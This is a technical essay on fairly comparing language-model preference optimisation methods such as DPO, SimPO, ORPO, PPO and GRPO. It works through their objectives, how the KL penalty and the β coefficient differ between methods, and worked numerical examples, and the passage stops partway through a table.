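# Fair comparison of preference optimisation methods with different KL regularisation

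## Preference optimisation and the role of the KL penalty

Preference optimisation is a stage of language-model training in which a model learns from comparisons between responses. A person, or another model, reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Training then makes responses like the preferred one more probable and responses like the other one less so. The stage usually follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example answers. In mathematical terms the model is a policy, a probability distribution $\pi(y\mid x)$ over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$, and most methods keep the trained policy near a fixed reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the SFT model itself. The common measure of how far the policy has moved is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

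$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows large when the trained policy often produces text that the reference policy would almost never produce.

Methods differ in how they constrain the policy, which makes their results hard to compare. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) presented a method whose loss has no reference policy. They reported that it beat Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), whose loss does have one, by up to 6.4 points on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2. In a footnote, they left a comparison with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used in the older approach, to future work.

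AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions from five datasets. GPT-4 Turbo acts as judge, comparing the tested model's answer to each question with an answer from GPT-4 Turbo. The benchmark reports a win rate, which is the share of questions on which the judge prefers the tested model, and a length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for verbosity. Arena-Hard, the other main benchmark in the SimPO paper, has 500 technical problem-solving queries. It also uses GPT-4 Turbo as judge, but its baseline is an older GPT-4 and its win rate is not corrected for length.

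Neither score depends on where the tested model started. A gap of 6.4 points could therefore mean that SimPO's loss makes better use of the same preference data, or that the two models moved different distances from their common starting point and a DPO run with weaker or stronger KL regularisation would have closed some of the gap. Distinguishing these explanations requires some mathematical tools, most of which come from the older approach.

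### From preference pairs to a penalised reward

A preference dataset is a list of triples: a prompt $x$, a winning response $y_w$ and a losing response $y_l$. To turn such pairs into something a model can maximise, most methods assume the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every response a hidden score $r(x,y)$, its reward, and makes the probability of a preference depend on the difference between two rewards:

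$$p(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal rewards each have a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. If one reward is higher by 1, that response's chance is about 73%, and if it is higher by 3, about 95%. DPO relies on the fact that these predictions depend only on the gap, so adding the same number to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change them.

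*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes the then-standard pipeline, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good demonstrations, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They then sample pairs of responses from the SFT model, collect people's preferences between them, and train a reward model whose scores fit those preferences under the Bradley–Terry model. The reward model is often a copy of the SFT model with an added layer that outputs a single number. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to find a policy that scores well on the reward model.

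Two algorithms are the most widely used for that last step. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) samples responses from the current policy and uses a second network to estimate how much better or worse each token turned out than expected. It then adjusts the token probabilities accordingly, with a clipping rule that limits each update. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced, doesn't use a second network. Instead, it samples several responses to the same prompt and scores each against the group's average.

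Either algorithm can maximise the same objective, which is the reward minus a penalty for drift:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

With a coefficient of $\beta$, one more nat of divergence (the unit used with natural logarithms) improves the objective only if it adds more than $\beta$ units of reward. In the classic implementation, developers subtract $\beta\,(\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x))$ from the reward of each sampled response and run PPO on the result.

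Rafailov and colleagues explain that the KL penalty keeps the policy close to the SFT model because the reward model was trained on that model's responses, so its scores are reliable only for similar text. A policy that moves too far away can get high scores for responses no person would prefer. They add that the penalty keeps responses diverse and stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes an experiment by Bai and colleagues that shows the first problem. They split a preference dataset in half and trained a reward model on each half, then used one to train the policy and the other to check the results. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first reward model stopped carrying over to the second. This is an early sign of overoptimisation, in which optimising a policy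 further against an imperfect reward makes it worse by the standard the reward was meant to represent.

The other main reason for the KL penalty is to preserve the model's existing abilities. Lambert reports work by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, who fine-tuned models on new tasks and found that the loss of old abilities tracked the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned policies, with an R² of 0.96, even though they measured the divergence only on prompts from the new task. They averaged over the original model's responses, whereas the RLHF penalty averages over the responses of the policy being trained, so the two KL values are not interchangeable. Given this link, it makes sense that practitioners talk about a "KL budget", meaning how far the policy may move from the original to gain reward.

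### The optimal policy, and how DPO uses it

The penalised objective has an exact solution. Dividing it by $-\beta$ and rearranging turns the problem into minimising the KL divergence between $\pi$ and one particular distribution, plus a term that does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so that distribution is the best policy:

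$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the sum of $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ over all possible responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by a factor that grows with its reward. A response that the reference policy never gives stays at probability zero whatever its reward.

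The value of $\beta$ alone can greatly change the optimal policy. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, one with reward 0 and one with reward 1, and the reference policy gives them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. With $\beta=1$, the optimal policy gives the better response 23% of the time, at a KL divergence of 0.07 nats from the reference. With $\beta=0.1$, it gives the better response more than 99.9% of the time, at a divergence of 2.30 nats, and the average reward is over four times as high. Both policies are exact optima of the same objective, with the same reward and reference policy, and differ only in $\beta$, so a table that listed them as two methods would really be comparing two values of $\beta$.

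Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a language model, because the sum runs over every possible text. RLHF avoids computing it by sampling. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO by finding a way to eliminate $Z(x)$.

Let $h_\pi(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ stand for the log-ratio between a policy $\pi$ and the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues begin by taking the logarithm of the formula for $\pi^*$ and solving it for the reward:

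$$r(x,y)=\beta\,h_{\pi^*}(x,y)+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Read in this direction, the equation says which reward a given policy would be optimal for. Next they put this expression into the Bradley–Terry model. Only the difference between two rewards matters there, and $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels. What remains is the probability of a preference in terms of the two policies alone. The last step is to put a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$ and fit it to the recorded preferences by maximum likelihood, exactly as one would fit a reward model:

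$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_w)-h_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_l)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

When training starts from the reference policy, both log-ratios are zero and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$. The loss falls as the winning response's log-ratio rises relative to the losing response's. The gradient weights each pair by how badly the current log-ratios misorder it, and Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model can degenerate.

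DPO needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training, which explains much of its popularity. Rafailov and colleagues describe it as implicitly optimising the same objective as RLHF. That holds at the optimum, under the Bradley–Terry assumption and with suitable data. However, DPO training doesn't compute a KL divergence. The reference policy enters the loss only through the probabilities it assigns to responses in the dataset, and $\beta$, which multiplies the KL penalty in RLHF, is instead a scaling factor inside a sigmoid.

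### SimPO and ORPO: the same pairs, no reference policy

Meng and colleagues had two complaints about DPO. The reference model costs memory and compute: dropping it cut run time by roughly 20% and peak GPU memory by about 10% against an ordinary DPO implementation. Their other complaint concerned a mismatch. DPO trains on a ratio between two models, but at generation time there is only one model, and what governs its output is roughly the average log-probability per token. Among the training pairs that DPO's implicit reward put in the right order, they found that almost half had the losing response as the more likely one by that average. So they used the average itself as the reward:

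$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right)\right]$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response, and $\gamma$ is a margin by which the winner's reward should exceed the loser's. This loss uses plain log-probabilities where the DPO loss uses log-ratios. It does not contain $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so its value for a given policy does not depend on which model the training started from. The starting model matters only as the point where gradient descent begins. The loss still has a $\beta$, but here it scales a gap in average log-probability and does not penalise drift from the reference model.

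A SimPO model need not drift far from its reference model. Meng and colleagues measured the divergence and call it reasonably small, which they credit to a small learning rate, varied preference data and the robustness of large models. They concede that, without an explicit constraint keeping it close to the reference, a model could in principle reach a low loss while its text degenerates, but they saw no such collapse in properly tuned runs.

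ORPO came out slightly earlier and goes further, since it removes the separate SFT stage too. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, started from an observation about fine-tuning. They trained a small model, OPT-350M, only on the chosen responses of a preference dataset and watched the probability of the rejected responses rise along with that of the chosen ones. Imitation alone teaches the general manner of the data, good and bad together. Their remedy was to add a mild penalty on the rejected response to the ordinary fine-tuning loss. Let $p_\theta(y\mid x)=\exp\big(\tfrac{1}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big)$, the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Then:

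$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[-\log p_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\lambda\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{1-p_\theta(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{1-p_\theta(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The first term is supervised fine-tuning on the winner. The second compares the odds of the two responses, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Hong and colleagues used a $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 0.25 in their main runs with 2.7- and 7-billion-parameter models. The fine-tuning term is much larger than the weighted odds term. If the average token probability is 0.5 for the winner and 0.4 for the loser, the fine-tuning term contributes 0.69 to the loss and the odds term, at $\lambda=0.1$, contributes 0.05.

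ORPO also lacks $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, though its fine-tuning term acts as a kind of anchor. *RainbowPO* (2024), which fits many such losses into one framework, treats this term as ORPO's regulariser. But the term pulls the policy towards the winning responses in the dataset. If a stronger model wrote those responses, this may well move the policy away from its starting point. The original recipe also begins from a pretrained model with no SFT checkpoint, so there is no agreed point from which to measure drift. When Meng and colleagues ran ORPO as a baseline, they started it from the same SFT checkpoint as every other method, and they say that this gave better results than starting from the base model. It also gives all the methods in their table a common starting point.

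### The penalty in 2026

In published work, the use of a KL penalty now depends on the kind of reward. Lambert writes that a KL penalty towards a reference policy remains the most popular form of regularisation and that most RLHF implementations use it as of 2026. However, many developers have dropped it in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer to a maths problem or runs code against tests. Lambert attributes this to longer training runs, in which the penalty hindered exploration, and to correctness checks being harder to game than a learned reward model. This account comes mostly from open work, because the developers of the most complex models have not released full details of their training.

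*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a fully open family of models, calls removing the KL term common practice and reports that doing so neither led to overoptimisation nor destabilised training. *LORE* (2025), on search relevance, removes the term to allow more exploration. It argues that after enough supervised fine-tuning the model already has its reasoning style and output format, so the constraint only narrows the search for better reasoning. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), on exam-style science problems, removes it because the policy and the reference model together did not fit into the memory of two H100 GPUs. A coefficient of zero therefore may not reflect a considered judgement about regularisation.

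Many teams keep the KL penalty. *ReviewGuard* (2026), on machine-assisted peer review, uses a frozen reference model and a coefficient of 0.1 to preserve base capabilities and prevent overoptimisation. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), on catalytic materials, also cites the risk that a drifting model loses its command of language and its output format. These statements explain why the penalty is used but don't test its effect. Some experiments do vary the coefficient. In *Where to Look* (2026), which covers models that explore a scene to reach a target viewpoint, the fine-tuned model scored 24.8% before reinforcement learning. GRPO training lowered the score to 15.0% with $\beta=0.05$ and to 9.4% with $\beta=0.01$. The stronger penalty limited the damage in this setting, but training did harm at both values, and removing the penalty would have been the wrong fix.

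*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a stronger result that supports the same view. In its small experiments with rewards only at the end of a task, GRPO without a KL term collapsed, with error rising over training. However, the models were trained from scratch and had no reference policy, so the penalty in those experiments measures distance from the policy that generated the latest batch. Such a penalty limits how fast the policy moves, but the policy can still end up far from where it started.

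Two runs described as "GRPO with $\beta=0.1$" can still apply the KL penalty differently. Developers have to estimate the divergence from sampled tokens, and *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes the options. InstructGPT, OpenAI's early RLHF model, used the plain log-ratio. DeepSeekMath, where GRPO first appeared, used a variant that is never negative. Both estimators equal the true KL divergence on average when the samples come from the current policy, but their gradients can differ, and it also matters whether the penalty is in the reward or in the loss. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems for 150 steps with $\beta=0.1$ throughout. The DeepSeekMath estimator placed in the loss, as in GRPO, has a biased gradient and did worse than every unbiased configuration. The plain log-ratio in the reward did best on the training domain.

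Other parts of training can still restrain the policy when the KL coefficient is zero. PPO and GRPO clip each update against the previous policy, and *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) sets the KL coefficient to 0.0 and relies on adjustable clipping thresholds instead. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), a small controlled study, uses no KL penalty and takes one gradient step per batch, so clipping never takes effect. Its remaining restraints are a low learning rate, a cap on gradient size and short runs, usually of 200 steps. Training on the model's own samples also seems to restrain the policy. In Lambert's account, Shenfeld and colleagues argue that among the many policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends to find those close to the original policy, because it only adjusts responses that the model already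 gives.

These results do not automatically apply to preference training. Dropping the penalty looks safest when a program can check the answer, and a preference dataset has no such program. A reward fitted to preferences is a proxy whether it is a separate model, as in RLHF, or implicit in the policy, as in DPO and SimPO.

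## What each method is trying to optimise

PPO and GRPO both maximise reward minus a KL penalty, so whichever reaches a higher value of that quantity is the better optimiser, at least on that problem. The comparison can include DPO under certain assumptions. It generally can't include SimPO or ORPO, because the policy that minimises either loss is not the policy that maximises the penalised reward, and more data or longer training would not change that. A results table comparing DPO with SimPO therefore supports a different conclusion from one comparing PPO with GRPO.

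The policy a loss favours is the one that would minimise it with unlimited preference data and perfect training. Real runs stop well short of that policy. But if two methods have different optima even under these conditions, a gap between their scores may be unrelated to how well either one optimises.

### PPO and GRPO

Even PPO and GRPO share an objective only loosely. After subtracting the group's average reward, GRPO usually divides by the group's standard deviation as well. Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *f-GRPO & Beyond*, worked out where this leads for GRPO without clipping and with very large groups. Let $\mu_t(x)$ and $s_t(x)$ be the mean and standard deviation of the rewards that the policy of round $t$ earns on prompt $x$. The next policy is then

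$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)-\mu_t(x)}{\beta\,s_t(x)}\right)$$

The mean is the same for every response to a prompt, so it drops out when the probabilities are scaled to add up to one. The standard deviation remains, which gives the RLHF optimum with a KL coefficient of $\beta s_t(x)$ instead of $\beta$. The effective penalty therefore varies from prompt to prompt.

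Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The standard deviation is 0.5 on a prompt that the model solves half the time, but about 0.1 on a prompt that it solves 1% or 99% of the time, where the effective penalty is a fifth as strong. PPO on the plain reward uses the same penalty coefficient on every prompt. If GRPO beats PPO at the same $\beta$, part of the reason may therefore be a weaker penalty on some prompts. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the two methods would have the same optimum.

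### When DPO and RLHF share an optimum

Rewards that differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt alone predict the same preferences and have the same optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, every family of rewards related in this way contains one of the form $\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$. DPO can therefore write the reward in terms of a policy and still express any pattern of preferences that the Bradley–Terry model can.

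For DPO and RLHF to end at the same policy, it is enough that all of the following hold:

- People's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model with finite rewards.
- The comparisons cover all the responses that the reference policy can produce, with enough labels to pin down the preference probabilities.
- The reward model can represent the true reward, and the policy network can represent the optimal policy.
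- Both methods use the same reference policy and the same $\beta$.
- Both training procedures actually reach their optimum.

Requiring finite rewards excludes some ordinary datasets. If one response always beats another, only an infinite reward gap fits the data. *SLIME* (2026), a paper on a newer preference loss, summarises Azar and colleagues' analysis of this case, which found that DPO's implicit reward tends towards infinity and the KL constraint stops having any effect.

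The policy each method picks also depends on the capacity of the policy network. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) proves that RLHF and DPO reach the same expected reward when the reward model can represent the true reward and the policy network can represent the optimal policy. It also considers the case where only the reward model is expressive enough. RLHF then picks the policy with the highest penalised reward among those the network can represent, whereas DPO picks the one whose log-ratios best fit the labelled pairs. These policies can differ because RLHF averages over responses sampled from the policy, while DPO averages over responses in the dataset.

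*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) studies this problem close to the starting policy. There, the relation between a reward and its best policy resembles a natural policy gradient step rather than the simple log-ratio that DPO relies on. A natural policy gradient step is a gradient step that accounts for how much each parameter change alters the policy's output.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that equivalence between the two methods also requires the optimal RLHF policy to give the winning response a higher probability than the losing one. This condition fails when the reference policy favours the losing response too strongly for the reward to offset. They claim that DPO and RLHF then optimise fundamentally different objectives.

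This condition looks unnecessary. DPO's derivation requires only that the reward gap between two responses equals $\beta$ times the gap between their log-ratios. That holds whichever response $\pi^*$ favours, as long as the reference policy gives both a nonzero probability. In the earlier two-response example, the RLHF optimum at $\beta=1$ produced the better response only 23% of the time, which breaks the proposed condition. With unlimited data, DPO still converges to that same policy, because its log-ratios differ by the reward gap of 1.

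Yang and colleagues accept that RLHF produces such a policy, which they call the optimal trade-off between reward and divergence. The weakness they describe is real, but it comes from regularising towards a poor reference policy, so DPO and RLHF share it. They also argue that DPO's gradient is weak when the reference policy strongly favours the losing response. At the start of training, however, the policy equals the reference policy, so DPO gives every pair the same weight of one half. Their method, Constrained Preference Optimization, adds constraints to make the policy favour the winning response outright. This changes the objective, so a higher benchmark score doesn't mean it optimises the RLHF objective better than DPO.

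### What SimPO converges to

Take two responses to one prompt, and suppose that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $p$. Let $d$ be the gap between their SimPO rewards:

$$d=\frac{\beta}{|y_1|}\log\pi(y_1\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_2|}\log\pi(y_2\mid x)$$

With the margin $\gamma$ set to zero, the average loss over many labels is $-p\log\sigma(d)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-d)$, which is lowest when $\sigma(d)=p$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that makes $d$ equal to the true reward gap. If this holds for every pair, SimPO's reward and the true reward differ only by a constant for each prompt. Solving for the log-probability gives

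$$\log\pi(y\mid x)=|y|\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}+c(x)\right)$$

where $c(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one.

If all responses have the same length $L$, this means that $\pi(y\mid x)$ is proportional to $\exp(L\,r(x,y)/\beta)$, which is the RLHF optimum with a uniform reference policy and a KL coefficient of $\beta/L$. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) get much the same result by replacing the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability, and then repeating DPO's derivation. The two derivations agree because the KL divergence from a uniform policy is a constant minus the entropy.

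The coefficient $\beta/L$ is tiny in practice. Meng and colleagues recommend a $\beta$ between 2.0 and 2.5. With $\beta=2$ and responses of 200 tokens, the coefficient is 0.01, and a reward gap of 1 would make the better response $e^{100}$ times as likely as the other. Training presumably stops long before that, so the final SimPO model depends largely on the learning rate and the length of the run.

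The match with RLHF no longer holds when response lengths differ. If two responses of 100 and 200 tokens have equal rewards and both average a log-probability of −0.5 per token, their total log-probabilities are −50 and −100, so the shorter one is $e^{50}$ times as likely. Under RLHF, two responses with equal rewards keep the probability ratio they had under the reference policy. Çağatan and Akgün say that length normalisation doesn't follow from the entropy objective. They describe it and the margin as practical additions, and say that SimPO is prone to severe length exploitation without the normalisation.

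A uniform reference policy explains SimPO only when the margin $\gamma$ is zero. *AlphaDPO* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents SimPO as DPO with a uniform reference policy $U$ and derives the margin as $\gamma=\beta\,(\log U(y_w\mid x)-\log U(y_l\mid x))$. But a uniform policy gives both responses the same probability, so this difference is zero. If $U$ is uniform over tokens instead, longer responses have lower probability, but dividing by length cancels the difference. Wu and colleagues answer that the reward model scores the winning and losing responses differently. This is true, but that difference is in the labels and doesn't change $U$.

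With a positive margin, the average loss is $-p\log\sigma(d-\gamma)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-d-\gamma)$. Setting its derivative to zero gives

$$p\,\sigma(\gamma-d)=(1-p)\,\sigma(\gamma+d)$$

For $p=0.75$ and $\gamma=1$, the solution is a gap of about 1.78, compared with 1.10 under the Bradley–Terry model. For $p=0.6$ the gap is 0.73 instead of 0.41, and for $p=0.9$ it is 3.10 instead of 2.20. A pair on which people split evenly still gets a gap of zero. The margin therefore exaggerates every preference, with the largest proportional increase for close pairs.

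Meng and colleagues note that Bradley–Terry models of sport call a term like SimPO's margin a home advantage. The analogy is loose because the home team is known before the match, whereas SimPO's margin always counts against whichever response won. With equal rewards and $\gamma=1$, the formula gives each response a 27% chance of beating the other, so the two chances add up to only 54%.

SimPO's margin can also make the optimal gaps for different pairs incompatible. If three responses have true rewards 0, 1 and 2, and $\gamma=1$, the optimal gap for each neighbouring pair on its own is 1.65. Those gaps would put the best and worst responses 3.30 apart, but the optimal gap for that pair on its own is 2.88. No policy can achieve all three gaps, so the optimum is a compromise that depends on how often each pair occurs in the dataset. DPO doesn't have this problem under the conditions listed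 above, and neither does SimPO without a margin.

### Objectives further from RLHF

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) points out that ORPO's odds ratio, unlike DPO's log-ratio, doesn't come directly from a reinforcement learning objective. ORPO's fine-tuning term also makes its optimum depend on who wrote the winning responses, even if people's preferences stay the same.

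To compare ORPO with other methods, Gorbatovski and colleagues moved the fine-tuning term into a separate earlier stage and added a scaling coefficient $\beta$ to the odds term. This makes the experiment cleaner, but the method they tested no longer optimises the original ORPO objective.

Some methods do not maximise a reward. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) train a model to predict which of two responses people would prefer, then look for a policy that no other policy beats in such comparisons, which is a Nash equilibrium. In one of their examples, three groups of people disagree about three responses. A slight change in the sizes of the groups makes the reward-maximising policy switch from always giving one response to always giving another, while the equilibrium policy gives each response about a third of the time.

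Munos and colleagues also show that maximising reward can conflict with winning comparisons even when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right. Suppose one policy always earns a reward of 1, and another earns 10 on a fifth of its responses and 0 on the rest. The second policy has twice the expected reward, but people would prefer the first policy's response 58% of the time.

"Nash Learning from Human Feedback" reports a summarisation experiment in which one version of Nash learning beat an RLHF baseline in 59.8% of comparisons, as judged by Google's PaLM 2. The paper does not claim that Nash learning is superior. It says a fair comparison is difficult because Nash learning relies on a preference model and RLHF on a reward model, so the comparison would have to account for the quality of those models.

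### A worked example

The numbers in this example are the author's own calculation, not a published result. A prompt has three possible responses of equal length. The reference policy assigns them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their true rewards are 0, 1 and 2. One method maximises reward minus the KL divergence from the reference policy, with $\beta=1$. The other is reference-free, like SimPO without a margin, and its coefficient is also 1 after division by length.

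For the KL-regularised method, multiplying each reference probability by $e$ to the power of its reward gives 0.600, 0.815 and 0.739, which add up to 2.154. Dividing by that total gives the probabilities 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. The expected reward is 1.06 and the KL divergence is 0.30.

The reference-free method leaves out the reference probabilities, so the weights are 1, 2.718 and 7.389, which sum to 11.107. The probabilities are then 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The expected reward rises to 1.58 and the KL divergence from the reference policy to 1.04.

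| Policy | Probabilities | Reward | KL | Reward − KL | Reward + entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.40 |
| KL-regularised, β = 1 | 0.28, 0.38, 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 | 0.77 | 2.16 |
| Reference-free | 0.09, 0.24, 0.67 | 1.58 | 1.04 | 0.54 | 2.41 |
| KL-regularised, β ≈ 0.51 | 0.08, 0.27, 0.65 | 1.58 | 1.04 | 0.54 | 2.40 |

On reward alone, the reference-free method scores much higher than the KL-regularised one. On reward minus KL, the KL-regularised method scores higher, 0.77 to 0.54. On reward plus entropy, the reference-free method's own objective, the reference-free method is ahead again. Each method scores higher on its own objective because its policy is the exact optimum of that objective.

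In the last row, lowering the KL-regularised method's $\beta$ to about 0.51 lets it move as far from the reference policy as the reference-free method does, and the reward gap disappears. The KL-regularised method is even slightly ahead, at 1.577 to 1.575, because no policy at a given KL divergence can have a higher reward than the KL-regularised optimum. The original reward gap of 0.51 came entirely from how far each method's settings let it move from the reference policy.

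GRPO with $\beta=1$ would reach yet another policy. Applying the formula of Haldar and colleagues repeatedly until the policy stops changing gives a reward of 1.26 at a KL divergence of 0.52. PPO with the same $\beta$ would reach a reward of 1.06, so a table could present GRPO as an improvement, even though each algorithm would have reached exactly the policy its own formula gives.

### Two objectives with one optimiser

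The example assumes that the reward is correct and training is perfect. Çağatan and Akgün ran a comparison in which neither assumption holds. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using the same reinforcement learning algorithm throughout. In some runs they subtracted a KL penalty from the learned reward, and in others they added a length-normalised entropy bonus, the online counterpart of SimPO's objective. GPT-4o-mini compared the models' summaries with human-written ones.

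The entropy runs were far less stable. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, where KL-regularised training works well, they all overoptimised, whatever the entropy coefficient. At $10^{-7}$, the smallest model improved on its SFT starting point, but it did about as well with the entropy coefficient set to zero. The 2.8-billion-parameter model did not beat its starting point with any entropy coefficient, even at learning rates of $10^{-7}$ and $5\times10^{-8}$.

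Çağatan and Akgün attribute the difference to how each term responds when a policy drifts. The KL penalty grows and pulls the policy back. The entropy bonus also grows, but it rewards the policy for producing less probable text, so nothing pulls it back. To check this, they reversed the sign of the entropy term, which prevented overoptimisation in the 1-billion-parameter model at the higher learning rate, but not in the 2.8-billion-parameter one.

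This experiment is better evidence about the objectives than a comparison of PPO with SimPO would be, because the optimiser stayed the same. It covers one task and one family of small models, with a single run per setting. The middle-sized model did worse than both the smaller and the larger one, which could be chance.

It also doesn't carry over to SimPO itself, which has a closely related objective but trains well on fixed datasets. Çağatan and Akgün suggest that the limited data and the fixed margin stabilise it. In a DPO run on the 1-billion-parameter model, they found that the reference policy's log-probability gap between winning and losing responses stayed within a fairly narrow range. The reference policy may therefore do little more in DPO than supply a roughly constant margin, much like SimPO's $\gamma$. However, they plotted batch averages, which can stay steady even when individual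 pairs differ widely.

### Does the objective matter if the model is good?

A practitioner could object that the differences between the objectives don't matter, because people use only the trained model. On this view, if the SimPO model gives better answers than the DPO model, it is the better model, whatever its loss was supposed to maximise.

This is right for someone choosing between two finished models. In the worked example, anyone who cares only about reward should choose the policy that scores 1.58 over the one that scores 1.06, however each was trained. Someone who also cares about things the reward score doesn't measure, such as varied answers or keeping the abilities the model had before training, can test the finished models for those too.

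The objection fails when the conclusion is about the loss function, because "SimPO's loss is better than DPO's" is a prediction about other people's training runs, on other models and data. In the worked example, that prediction would be wrong for anyone willing to change $\beta$. Switching to the reference-free method because of the first three rows would gain nothing over keeping the KL-regularised method and halving $\beta$.

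An intermediate question is whether one complete recipe, meaning a loss with its recommended settings, beats another. A team that can do only one training run has good reason to ask this, and it can be answered even when the methods have different objectives. But the result depends on the settings as well as the loss, so better settings can reverse it. Gorbatovski and colleagues found something like this when they tuned each of several preference losses in the same pipeline. Many of the advantages reported in earlier papers disappeared, and the other methods did about as well as DPO or worse. The choice between DPO's log-ratio and ORPO's odds ratio made little difference. It mattered more whether the loss compared the two responses with each other or scored each one separately.

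## Why the same regularisation coefficient does not mean the same restraint

RLHF, DPO and SimPO each have a coefficient written as β, but it has different units in different losses. Researchers sometimes run two methods over the same grid of β values to treat them equally, but this doesn't ensure equal restraint. Even within one loss, β alone doesn't determine how far the policy moves, because that also depends on the labels, the responses missing from the dataset, and how fast and how long the model trains.

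### What β multiplies

In RLHF, β sets how much reward is subtracted per nat of KL divergence from the reference policy. PPO applies this penalty token by token, as *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu et al., 2026) explains. The penalty's effect depends on the scale of the reward. If a developer doubles every score from the reward model and leaves β at 0.1, the optimal policy is the same as if they had kept the original scores and halved β to 0.05. In DPO, the Bradley–Terry model fixes the scale, because a reward gap of 1 always corresponds to a 73% probability of preferring the higher-reward response. RLHF and DPO at β = 0.1 therefore have the same optimal policy only if the reward model's scores stay on that scale.

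DPO multiplies β by a log-ratio summed over the response, whereas SimPO multiplies it by an average per token. Let $g$ be the amount by which the winning response's average log-probability exceeds the losing one's. SimPO's loss on the pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta g-\gamma)$, and the expression inside the sigmoid reaches zero when

$$g=\frac{\gamma}{\beta}\ \text{nats per token}$$

At that gap the loss is $\log 2$ and the pair has a gradient weight of one half, the same as every DPO pair at the start of training. Meng and colleagues recommend a β of 2.0 to 2.5 and a γ of 0.5 to 1.5, so the gap, γ/β, lies between 0.5/2.5 = 0.2 and 1.5/2.0 = 0.75 nats per token. If both responses have 200 tokens, that is 40 to 150 nats in total. In their own experiments the gap ranged more widely, from 0.12 nats per token for Mistral-Instruct to 0.8 for Mistral-Base.

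For two responses of 200 tokens each, DPO at β = 0.1 needs a summed gap of only 10 nats, or 0.05 per token, to predict the winner with 73% confidence. The table gives the gaps at which each loss reaches 50% and 73% confidence at this length.

| Loss | Settings | Gap for 50% (nats) | Gap for 73% (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | β = 0.1 | 0 | 10 |
| DPO | β = 0.01 | 0 | 100 |
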